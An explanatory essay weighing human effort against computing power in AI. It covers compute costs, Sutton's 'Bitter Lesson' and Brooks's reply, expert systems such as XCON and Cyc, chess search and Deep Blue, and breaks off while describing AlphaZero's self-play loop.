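# Human effort and computing power in building AI: which designs turn raw computation into capability

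## The resources that go into an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that otherwise take human thought, such as recognising speech, playing chess or writing software. There are two broad ways to improve such a system. People can work on it by writing in what they know, feeding it examples or devising a better method, or they can leave the program much as it is and let it do more calculation. Researchers have argued for decades over how far the extra calculation can replace human work. The answer depends a good deal on the design, because some designs keep improving as computers get faster, while others stop improving however much hardware is added. Anyone estimating the cost of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can, has to decide how many researchers and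 how much computation to include, and whether more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

### Human effort and computation

Human effort comes in three forms. People encode knowledge when they write facts or rules about a task into a program, such as the rule that a rook in chess is worth more on an open file. They prepare data and feedback when they collect recordings, label photographs or mark a system's answers as good or bad. They also invent general methods, such as a new procedure for training a network, that may work for both chess and photographs.

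In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that AI companies still rent in large numbers, peaks at just under 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

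AI companies use compute for three purposes. Training compute is used to fit a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Inference compute runs the finished system whenever it answers, acts or searches. Experiment compute is used to test ideas.

The training run that produces a famous model usually accounts for a minority of its developer's spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went on the final runs that produced released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese firms whose stock-market filings made the calculation possible. The rest went on experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that were never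 released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a big training run does, so their share of the FLOP performed is probably lower than their share of the spending. Inference is a separate expense, which Epoch AI, the research group for which Denain and Wu were writing, puts at $1.8 billion for OpenAI in 2024.

MiniMax and Z.ai have both spent more on research compute than on staff. By Epoch AI's reading of its accounts, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models what happens when AI speeds up AI research, treats labour, data and each of the three uses of compute as separate inputs, because a shortage of any one could hold up the rest.

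### Architecture and its assumptions

An architecture is the fixed structure that people choose before a system learns or searches. It may be a rule base, which is a list of handwritten if-then statements, or a neural network such as the transformer, the design used in today's language models. A general method uses little knowledge of the particular task and improves with more computation. Two general methods are search, in which the program tries many possible moves or answers and keeps the best, and learning, in which it adjusts its parameters to fit examples or experience.

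Every architecture makes some solutions easier to learn than others, a built-in tendency called inductive bias. The usual example is the convolutional network, long the standard choice for images, which applies the same small filter to every part of a picture. Whatever it learns about a cat in the top left corner therefore also applies to a cat in the bottom right. A network without that assumption has to learn what cats look like in each position, which takes more examples and far more computation. People have to build the assumption into the design only once, and it reduces the computation needed for every later run.

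### When one input can replace another

Suppose a team can build a speech recogniser of a certain accuracy with ten researcher-years and ten units of compute. The table shows how much compute the team would need to reach the same accuracy with fewer researcher-years, in one case where the two inputs replace each other easily and in another where they don't. The numbers are invented, but each column follows a consistent rule.

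| Researcher-years | Compute needed, inputs easy to swap | Compute needed, inputs hard to swap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 12 | 13 |
| 6 | 15 | 30 |
| 5 | 17 | no amount is enough |
| 0 | 40 | no amount is enough |

If compute can easily substitute for researchers, the team can do without researchers altogether by using four times the compute. If substitution is hard, replacing the first two researcher-years takes little extra compute, replacing the next two takes more than twice the compute, and the project fails if it halves its staff, no matter how much hardware it buys.

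Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a cost-conscious team raises its ratio of compute to researchers when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers. The middle column has an elasticity of 2 and the right-hand column an elasticity of one half. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and when compute gets cheaper the team uses so much more of it that compute's share of the budget rises. Below 1, they are complements, and the share spent on people rises because there are too few of them to make use of the cheaper compute. Whether the elasticity for AI research is above or below 1 is unsettled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found that compute and researchers were strong substitutes in one version of its model, but strong complements once it accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments.

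How much a system gains from more computing power depends heavily on its architecture. On a computer twice as fast, a rule-based system gives the same answers in half the time, while a chess program that searches can look further ahead in the same time.

### Sutton's argument

The best-known case for betting on computation is a short essay from March 2019. Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over seventy years of AI research and found the same sequence again and again:

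1. Researchers try to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way of further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" takes its examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson was bitter for researchers who had spent years building human knowledge into their systems, because general methods that used more computation worked better.

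Sutton ultimately attributes the pattern to the continuing exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation. This is a broader version of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He says most researchers work as if the computation available to them were constant. If it were, they would be right to rely on human knowledge, because there would be hardly any other way to improve. But "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project", massively more computation becomes available, and plans that made sense for a fixed amount look poor.

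Computing power for AI is still getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the performance that the average dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. It grew only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a slower long-term pace, with a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

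The price of skilled labor has not fallen nearly as much. Median pay for computer research scientists in the United States rose 14% in six years, from $122,840 in May 2019 to $140,300 in May 2025, according to WageDex, a site that republishes official wage figures. After inflation, pay did not rise, but the price of computation fell about fivefold over the same period, even at Epoch AI's slower rate.

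A researcher's annual pay of $140,000 would cover renting one H100 chip for about 51,000 hours at the mid-October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour. That price comes from the transaction index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The pay figure is close to the median of $140,910 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for May 2024, and this example assumes the same pay in 2026. Running at 25% of its peak speed, the chip would perform about 4.5 × 10²² FLOP in those hours. Real workloads never reach the peak, and Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% of it for most training.

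Nvidia's flagship chip in 2016, the P100, sold for $5,700. The H100 came out at $34,000 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar. If rents follow purchase prices, the same pay would have rented a seventeenth as much computation in 2016. Nvidia's newer GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100.

| Date and chip | FLOP for $140,000 |
|---|---|
| 2016, P100 | about 3 × 10²¹ |
| 2026, H100 | about 4.5 × 10²² |
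| 2026, GB300 | about 10²³ |

These figures are rough. A leading laboratory pays its researchers far more than the national median, but higher pay multiplies every row by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged. Epoch AI lists a 2010 language model from Johns Hopkins University that took 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train, and one researcher's pay would now cover that training run about 800,000 times.

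Most of the recent growth in computing power, though, has come from companies spending more money rather than from cheaper chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Sutton's essay relies on a trend in hardware, which can continue for longer than spending can keep growing at this rate.

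The price figures also leave a gap in the argument, because cheaper computation overtakes built-in knowledge only if that knowledge stops helping as the system grows. Suppose a year of careful hand-coding makes a system as good as one with four times the compute. If computation per dollar grows 49% a year, a fixed budget buys four times as much after about three and a half years. But if the hand-coded part still works on the bigger machine, the team that has it keeps its fourfold advantage, and the year was well spent. The argument therefore depends on the third of Sutton's steps. He supports it by saying that time spent on one approach is time taken from the other, that researchers become attached to what they have built, and that hand-written knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale. These are observations about how research usually goes, and Sutton grants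 that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other".

### Brooks's reply

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton had counted one sort of human ingenuity and missed the others. Convolution, at the front end of the network, is a human design, and Brooks reckoned that making a network learn it from scratch would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude. Human knowledge also enters through labels. Brooks describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that error, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's colour under different lighting. Engineers could build a stage for colour constancy into the network, or they could pay people to assemble and label enough pictures to teach it. Brooks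 regards the labelling as "just as much building knowledge in". Somebody also has to choose the network and the training regime. He calls it sleight of hand to leave all this out, and wants to count everything a solution requires, including electricity and human work at every stage.

This accounting is hard to fault. Sutton himself writes that modern vision systems use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", which concedes that people put those in. More recent figures are also consistent with a large role for ingenuity. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year for frontier models. Chips improving by half each year cannot explain a drop that large. Better methods and smaller models must account for much of the rest, perhaps along with thinner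 profit margins.

The human work Brooks lists weakens Sutton's prediction less than Brooks supposed, because some of it doesn't have to be repeated as systems grow. Researchers had to invent convolution only once, and it then worked in networks of every size. Labels, however, have to be produced for each new task, and a bigger network generally needs more of them. If human ingenuity shifts toward ideas that many systems can use, human effort per unit of capability can fall a long way, though never to zero.

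Brooks also argued that nobody can count on cheap computation. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. That has not happened with AI chips, whose performance has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. But part of that gain came from using less precise numbers, and little more can be gained this way because the common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

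Prices can also rise in the short term, so a ten-year trend is of little help to a laboratory budgeting for the next twelve months. One-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), as demand for AI agents and open models exceeded the supply of chips. A researcher's pay bought roughly 60% more H100 time in autumn 2025 than a year later, when the price was $2.74, though that figure comes from a different index.

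Brooks was half right about affordability. He warned that only very large companies could pay for this kind of training and that it was "not a sustainable model". Individuals and university departments did fall behind, as he predicted, but the companies have kept paying. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts spending on compute and infrastructure by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023.

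### Discoveries and methods of discovery

Sutton's second lesson bears on Brooks's complaint. He wrote that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to write down how people think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. They should instead build in "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. The system should be able to discover as people do, without containing what people have already discovered. Sutton still sees plenty for people to do, but he wants them to invent methods instead of encoding knowledge.

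The line between discoveries and methods for making discoveries is less clear than Sutton makes it sound. Convolution expresses a symmetry, namely that an object stays the same object when it moves across the picture. Symmetries are on his list of things to leave out, yet he counts convolutional networks among the successes. Convolution could be called a discovery about images or part of a method for making such discoveries. Anyone designing an architecture has to decide between the two, and Sutton gives no test for doing so.

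Sutton does not give a date either. Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, points out that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, and that in the meantime the best system may well combine expert knowledge with heavy computation. He guesses that the self-taught game programs of the late 2010s would have lost badly on the hardware of 1997. Nielsen treats the lesson as a rule of thumb to keep in mind while checking each case. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are enough like search and learning for the approach to keep winning. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine-learning models, fairly describes Sutton's argument as historical, since he picked four fields in which the general method had already won and did not count the general methods that failed despite a great deal of computation.

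That omission matters most to anyone who has to choose a design. Sutton never wrote "scale is all you need", though some readers have reduced the essay to that slogan. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient network design, sets out to refute it. Sutton named search and learning, two very large families of methods, but did not say which members of them turn extra computation into capability at a good rate. Generality by itself is a poor guide. The multi-layer perceptron, a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, assumes less about images than a convolutional network does. By Sutton's standard it should be the better choice, but when Nielsen looked at attempts to use it on images, he thought they seemed like stunts.

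## Knowledge written in by hand

Nearly everything an expert system can do comes from rules that people wrote into it, which makes its design about as different as possible from that of the multi-layer perceptron. Expert systems were the best-known commercial AI products of the 1980s.

### Building a rule base

A knowledge engineer, the person who builds the system, starts by interviewing somebody who does the job well, preferably over real cases. The engineer turns the answers into if-then rules and loads them into an inference engine, a general program that compares the rules with the facts at hand and adds whatever follows. A shipping clerk's knowledge might begin like this:

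1. If a parcel contains a laptop, it contains a lithium battery.
2. If a parcel contains a lithium battery, it is hazardous.
3. If a parcel is hazardous and going abroad, it travels by sea.
4. If a parcel travels by sea, it takes 30 days.

Suppose the clerk enters that the parcel contains a laptop and is going abroad. On each pass, the engine checks the rules and applies one that adds something new. After four passes, it has concluded that the parcel contains a battery, is hazardous, travels by sea and takes 30 days. The fifth pass adds nothing, so the engine stops. That takes at most 20 checks, or 20 microseconds if each check takes one microsecond. A computer a million times faster would reach the same four conclusions in 20 picoseconds, but no others. Neither machine can conclude anything about a parcel that contains a power drill, because no rule mentions drills.

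The engineer then tests the rules on more cases and finds conflicts. Suppose the clerk also said that urgent parcels travel by air. An urgent laptop going abroad would then have to travel by both air and sea. The engineer goes back to the clerk, learns that safety comes first, and adds "unless it is hazardous" to the rule about urgent parcels. Later, somebody sends a laptop without its battery, and rule 1 needs an exception too. Each repair requires a person who understands both the job and the rules already in the system.

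Such a system fails badly outside its subject. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper from the Cyc project described below, gives the example of a program with many useful rules about skin diseases that can't be applied to anything else. If a user describes reddish spots on a rusty car, the program may diagnose measles, because nobody programmed in the fact that cars don't get ill.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

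The best-known commercial success was XCON, originally called R1, at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered DEC's VAX computers to their own specifications, and someone had to work out which components would make a complete, working machine. DEC tried and failed to write a conventional program for this, then brought in the AI researcher John McDermott. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, the resulting system had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

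XCON rarely had to search through alternatives, because its rules determined what to do next at almost every step. It would therefore have gained little from a faster computer.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, that about half of them changed every year, and that changing them was becoming steadily harder. That is about 3,100 rules a year, or 12 every working day. By then DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language, RIME, largely to make maintenance easier. Still, $25 million a year comes to about $4,000 per rule, enough to pay for a lot of maintenance.

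A small calculation shows how upkeep limits the size of a rule base. Let N be the number of rules, C the number that the staff can write or revise in a year, and f the fraction of existing rules that need revision each year. If revising a rule takes as much work as writing one, the rule base grows at the rate

dN/dt = C − fN

and stops growing at N = C/f. With f at one half, as at DEC, the ceiling is two years' worth of the team's work. In a subject where only 5% of the rules change each year, the same team could maintain ten times as many. Processor speed doesn't appear in the formula.

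The limit is tighter if rules interfere with one another. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 rules and about 19 million among 6,200. Most pairs never interact, and a careful engineer separates the rules into groups. But if the chance that a rule needs repair rises in proportion to the number of other rules, total repair work grows with N², and the limit becomes proportional to the square root of C. Doubling the number of rules then takes four times the staff. The extra rules may also cover rarer cases than the early ones, so the work needed for each additional case rises even faster.

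### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Getting knowledge from people was the part of the work that nobody could speed up much, and researchers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Experts often can't explain how they do what they do, and everyday knowledge is even harder to extract because people don't notice they are using it.

In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to remove the bottleneck by writing down common sense once, so that later programs could build on it. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, planned to encode about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with the unstated knowledge a reader needs to understand them. A team of 10 to 50 people would then add the remaining 30,000 or so articles by copying and editing the most similar existing entry, such as the one for lions when adding panthers.

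Lenat and colleagues estimated that data entry would take about 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day, and that the encyclopedia would be finished by 1993. The plan relied on the work getting easier. In 1985 an average article required dozens of new common-sense entries, and they guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles.

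The team's examples show how much there was to write down. The first article they tried was three sentences about coke, the fuel. Understanding it took knowledge such as that half a piece of coke is still coke, that harder things tend to be less porous, and that nobody runs an industrial process unless the product is worth more than the ingredients. Another article stated that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. The team found six things this could mean, including small compared with a metre stick, small compared with the rest of the bird, and smaller in proportion to the body than the wings of other water birds. The language they used to represent knowledge needed a separate relation for each meaning.

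### What Cyc cost

Lenat reported in *CYC* (1995) that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-written axioms using roughly 100,000 general concepts. The project then continued as a company, Cycorp. The University of Mannheim's *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025) gives totals for 2017, and Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, gives totals after 40 years.

| Source | Person-years | Assertions | Total cost | Cost per assertion |
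|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat, for 1995 | 100 | 1 million | not given | about $10, at $100,000 per person-year |
| University of Mannheim, for 2017 | about 1,000 | 21 million | $120 million | $5.70 |
| Liu, after 40 years | 2,000 | 30 million | $200 million | $6.70 |

The totals don't fit together perfectly, and the cost per entry varied widely around the $6.70 average. At $100,000 per person-year and 2,000 hours a year, $6.70 pays for eight minutes of work. Cyc's staff estimated that a single rule took about 80 minutes, including working out what it should be and testing it, which comes to $67. Many entries must have taken much less time. Assertions added after 2015 seem to have cost less than a dollar each, possibly because many of them encoded business rules that a customer had already written down.

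The University of Mannheim also records an early estimate that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. Cyc ended up with 120 times as many assertions and took almost six times as much labour. If an assertion is comparable to a rule, the staff entered knowledge about 20 times faster than the estimate implied. The estimate was wrong mainly because common sense involved far more knowledge than anyone had expected.

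Cyc's staff used general rules to reduce the number they had to write. To let Cyc tell a moose from a mouse, they loaded the biologists' classification of species and added a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is a branch of the other. Writing a separate rule for each pair of species would have taken about 100 million rules for the 10,000 most common types of living thing. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, credit generalisations like this with keeping the job to a few million person-hours instead of a trillion. Cycorp also experimented with larger teams, but total output generally fell because the work lost coherence and reporting chains grew longer.

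### More computation for the same rules

Unlike the parcel system, which runs out of conclusions after four steps, Cyc can keep drawing new ones. Its rules are general, and its logic can express statements about beliefs, plans and other statements. Lenat and Marcus estimated that a few steps of reasoning could therefore yield trillions of trillions of new conclusions. More computing power should have helped such a system.

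In one example, the program must work out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It has six relevant rules, including that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, and that happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling, then combines the rules two at a time until it reaches a contradiction, about six steps after establishing that the parent loves the daughter. The contradiction shows that the assumption is wrong, so the program concludes that the person is smiling.

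This is easy with six rules, but with tens of millions the program has to find the few that matter. If ten rules could apply at every step, there are 10ⁿ possible chains of n steps, and a computer a thousand times faster can explore chains only three steps longer. Cyc's staff saw this problem in their general theorem prover, which could in principle tackle any question but was used only when faster methods failed. More than a million queries in a row that reached it ran out of time. Records showed that this had been happening for decades, while computers became thousands of times faster. Around 2013 the staff switched the prover off, and Cyc sometimes ran a little faster without it.

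Cyc had 20 specialised reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023, including one for quadratic equations and another for balancing chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow on a new task, its staff showed human experts its reasoning, asked how they avoided all those steps, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer. In this design, human effort replaced computation, which is the opposite of what Sutton recommends.

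### The critical mass that never came

Cyc's founders planned to write only part of its knowledge by hand. Lenat argued that a program can't understand text without common sense and can't learn common sense from text it doesn't understand. The founders expected a million hand-written axioms to form a "critical mass" that would let Cyc gather further knowledge by reading and learning, starting in the mid-1990s.

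Cyc reached the planned million axioms on time, but it did not start learning on schedule. In 1995 Lenat still had very high hopes for the next ten years. In the early 2000s the company planned to have volunteers teach Cyc over the internet, and expected 100 million assertions by 2007. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for commercial use, with projects such as finding patients for clinical studies. In 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus, people were still checking each axiom by hand before adding it.

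Cycorp survived as a business, which few AI companies of the 1980s managed. But the publicly known commercial uses of Cyc resemble ordinary database and expert-system work, and Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence. The system also had little influence on other researchers. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, suggests that this may be because Cyc was closed to outsiders.

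Language models broke the circle by learning from raw text, with no hand-written foundation, and they picked up a great deal of common sense on the way. Lenat had argued that this couldn't work, using pairs of sentences such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence." He wrote that statistics do not settle who "they" are. Current language models handle such sentences without trouble. He was right about the statistics of his day, which mostly counted how often words appeared together, and no computer of 1984 could have trained a large language model. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, a recent proposal for a shared knowledge base, treats the need for something like Cyc as still undecided after 30 years. For understanding ordinary language, at least, it looks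 settled that a program can do without such a resource.

### Statistics against linguists' rules

Speech recognition went through the same change much earlier. In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in which some teams wrote their knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their programs. Others used hidden Markov models, which estimated from recordings how likely one sound was to follow another and needed much more computation. Sutton considers the statistical methods the winners, and they later dominated the field.

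Rule-based machine translation required linguists to write dictionaries and grammar rules for each pair of languages. Statistical systems instead counted how phrases corresponded in documents that people had already translated for other reasons. In a 2005 evaluation by the American standards agency NIST, Google's statistical system scored 0.51 on Arabic to English, while the largely rule-based system from Systran, one of the oldest translation companies, scored 0.11. The scores use BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a translation's phrasing overlaps with human translations. BLEU tends to underrate rule-based systems, so the scores exaggerate the difference in quality. Even so, Google dropped Systran from its public translation service in 2007.

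In a 2001 study, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft measured how the amount of training data affected programs that choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". This task needs no paid labelling, because any well-edited text already contains the right answer. They trained four learning programs on up to a billion words, about a thousand times as much as was usual for the problem. All four kept improving, and the worst program with a billion words did better than the best with a million. Banko and Brill concluded that researchers should reconsider how much effort they put into better algorithms compared with collecting more text. They didn't test hand-written rules, but they showed that programs that learn from data could be improved by giving them more text and the computing time to process it.

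### Where rules still pay

XCON was still a reasonable choice. DEC had experts to interview and a well-defined job, and it could write a rule for a component as soon as engineers had designed it. A learning system would have needed thousands of past orders that included that component. Rules work best where the subject is narrow, examples are scarce and little changes from year to year. XCON's subject was narrow, but it changed enough that the rules needed a lot of maintenance.

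Rules are also easy to inspect. Cyc can print every step behind a conclusion, with the origin of each fact and rule, so someone who disagrees can find the faulty rule and change it. Lenat and Marcus consider this essential wherever errors have serious consequences. They contrast Cyc with ChatGPT, which in 2023 wrote that Romeo commits suicide and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Newer models seldom get such simple questions wrong, so the example is dated, but the point about inspection still holds. A readable argument can still be wrong, however. Cyc's rules are true only by default, and if each step in a chain of 20 is 95% reliable and the errors are independent, all 20 hold only 36% of the time.

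Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine logic and language models so that each could check the other. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, doesn't expect Cyc as it stands to replace them. In *Doug Lenat 1950–2023*, he argues that researchers still have to get machines to represent and reason about common sense, whatever the method. The 2025 paper on trustworthy AI criticizes Cyc for being proprietary and complex, and proposes a different commonsense reasoner.

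Language models have made formal knowledge very cheap to write. In 2025, researchers released GPTKB v1.5, a knowledge base of 100 million facts that they had extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for about $14,000. That is roughly a seventieth of a cent per fact; Cyc's average assertion cost nearly 50,000 times as much. This comparison overstates GPTKB's advantage, because most of Cyc's assertions are general rules, while GPTKB's entries are simple statements linking two things, such as a person and a birthplace. Cyc would normally look up facts like these in a database.

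They also lack Cyc's hand-checking. A program can flag some contradictions, as Cyc's own tools did for its staff, but it can't catch a false statement that is consistent with everything else. Checking each of those 100 million facts by hand for one minute would take more than 800 person-years and cost about $83 million at Cyc's rate of pay.

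## Search: spending computation on each decision

The rules of chess fit on a page or two, but they allow more positions than any computer could ever examine. A program that searches through those positions can therefore always use a faster machine, unlike the parcel rules.

### Counting a game tree

To choose a move, a chess program tries each of its legal moves, each reply the opponent could make, each answer to that reply, and so on. Programmers call these branching possibilities a game tree and one move by one player a ply. If every position offers b moves (about 35 in chess), looking d plies ahead leads to b^d final positions.

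The program scores each final position with an evaluation function, which might simply add up the values of the pieces. It then works back to the current position, choosing the highest-scoring move at each of its own turns and assuming the opponent will choose the lowest-scoring move at each of theirs.

Most of this work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has found that a bishop move keeps the game level. It then tries a knight move and finds a reply that lets the opponent win the program's queen. It can reject the knight move without checking the other 34 replies, because that one reply already makes it worse than the bishop move. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never makes the final choice worse. It saves the most work when the program tries the best moves first. With b moves per position and an even search depth of d plies, the program then has to evaluate only 2b^(d/2) − 1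 positions.

| Plies | Positions without pruning | Positions with ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3 million |

At a million positions per second, searching eight plies ahead would take 26 days without pruning and three seconds with ideal pruning. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. For ideal pruning, the gain is about 600 at four plies and 750,000 at eight, so this human idea becomes more valuable as faster computers search deeper.

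Because a program can't identify the best move in advance, a good one estimates it by running a shallow search and using the results to order the moves for a deeper one. It also tries promising captures early and stores its results for positions that different move orders can reach. In chess, Othello and checkers, these techniques make the search almost as efficient as it would be if the program always tried the best move first.

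### What one more ply buys

Even with ideal pruning, each extra ply in chess multiplies the work by about six on average, the square root of 35. Elo ratings measure the resulting gain in playing strength. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, and 250 gives 81%.

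In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a programmer at Bell Labs, had versions of his chess machine Belle that searched to different depths play each other. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version. Such short matches are noisy, but on average an extra ply added about 250 rating points. Each extra ply took about 5.5 times the computation, or nearly two and a half doublings, so each doubling of speed added about 100 points. Thompson found that the gains got smaller above a rating of about 2,000, the level of a strong club player.

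Later experiments gave a similar figure. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reported that a chess program scored roughly 80% against a version searching one ply less, a lead of about 240 rating points. In Othello and checkers, though, each extra ply helped less than the one before. *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) argued that the steady gains in chess were misleading and came from properties of the game and of the programs. Gains must eventually shrink in any game, because play cannot improve once it is perfect.

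For modern chess programs, the gains from extra search seem to be shrinking. In a forum discussion titled *Computer Chess Strength*, one programmer estimated that an extra ply adds about 50 rating points, partly because today's programs skip many moves and so reach each new depth with less computation but also less accuracy. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports a test in which Stockfish, a leading free chess program, played a copy of itself that had half the thinking time. Halving the time lowered the rating by only 14 points, against a usual estimate of 70. However, a 100-game match has a margin of error of a few dozen points, and strong programs draw so often that rating differences between them shrink. The loss was much steeper at very short thinking times.

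### Trading knowledge for search

A chess program would need no search if it had perfect knowledge of the game, and no knowledge beyond the rules if it could search every game to its end. Real programs use both knowledge and search. In the 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, described the possible mixtures as a curve along which a program with less knowledge can play equally well by searching more.

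Thompson's figures show how much extra speed a program needs to gain rating points at different places on such a curve. If doubling the speed adds 100 points, then a piece of chess knowledge that adds 100 points is equivalent to one doubling. But evaluating a position more carefully takes time, and if the new knowledge halves the program's speed, the program gains nothing. If faster computers then push the program to a depth where a doubling adds only 30 points, the same knowledge, with the same slowdown, leaves it 70 points better off.

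Adding knowledge to a chess program helps only if deeper search hasn't made that knowledge redundant. A rule that penalises leaving a piece open to capture is of little use to a program whose search already finds the capture. The damage from a weak pawn structure may take 30 moves to appear, so a rule about pawns remains useful at much greater search depths.

To separate the effects of knowledge and search, Schaeffer and Marsland held their program Phoenix to a five-ply search and removed its middlegame knowledge step by step, measuring how much each routine mattered. Hans Berliner and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University varied the speed of two programs, HiTech and LoTech, a version of HiTech with most of its knowledge removed. Both programs grew stronger with speed, but along very different curves, and neither curve matched Thompson's results for Belle. Even within chess, the amount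 of search that can substitute for a given amount of knowledge is not fixed.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, a win usually credited to raw speed. It examined up to 200 million positions a second, using 480 custom chess chips spread over a 30-node supercomputer. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that one original goal for Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, was to see what would happen if a chess machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster.

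A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. At 100 rating points per doubling, it would have raised a machine from 2,300 to 3,300, about 500 points above Kasparov. A player with that lead should score about 95%, but Deep Blue scored 58%. Six games are too small a sample to prove much, but the result is consistent with Thompson's finding that gains shrink at higher ratings.

By then the designers no longer treated speed as the main priority. They wanted the chip to include every evaluation term in the chess books, plus terms for the known weaknesses of computer players. They also left connections for additional hardware in case new weaknesses turned up. Kasparov had won the first match in 1996. Murray Campbell of the IBM team told AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that they made the system twice as fast for the rematch but also "added a lot more knowledge about chess". Because this knowledge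 was built into the chips, it slowed the search far less than it would have in software. Deep Blue needed a great deal of computation and years of expert work that was useful only for chess.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, replaced the handwritten evaluation with one that it learned by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that starts from random play:

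1. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the final result.
2. The program runs 800 simulations from that position. Each one follows moves that have a high probability, have led to good predictions so far, and haven't had many visits yet.
3. The program picks its move according to how often the simulations visited each option, and carries on until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
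4. Training adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z, and the probabilities p move closer to the shares of visits, π.

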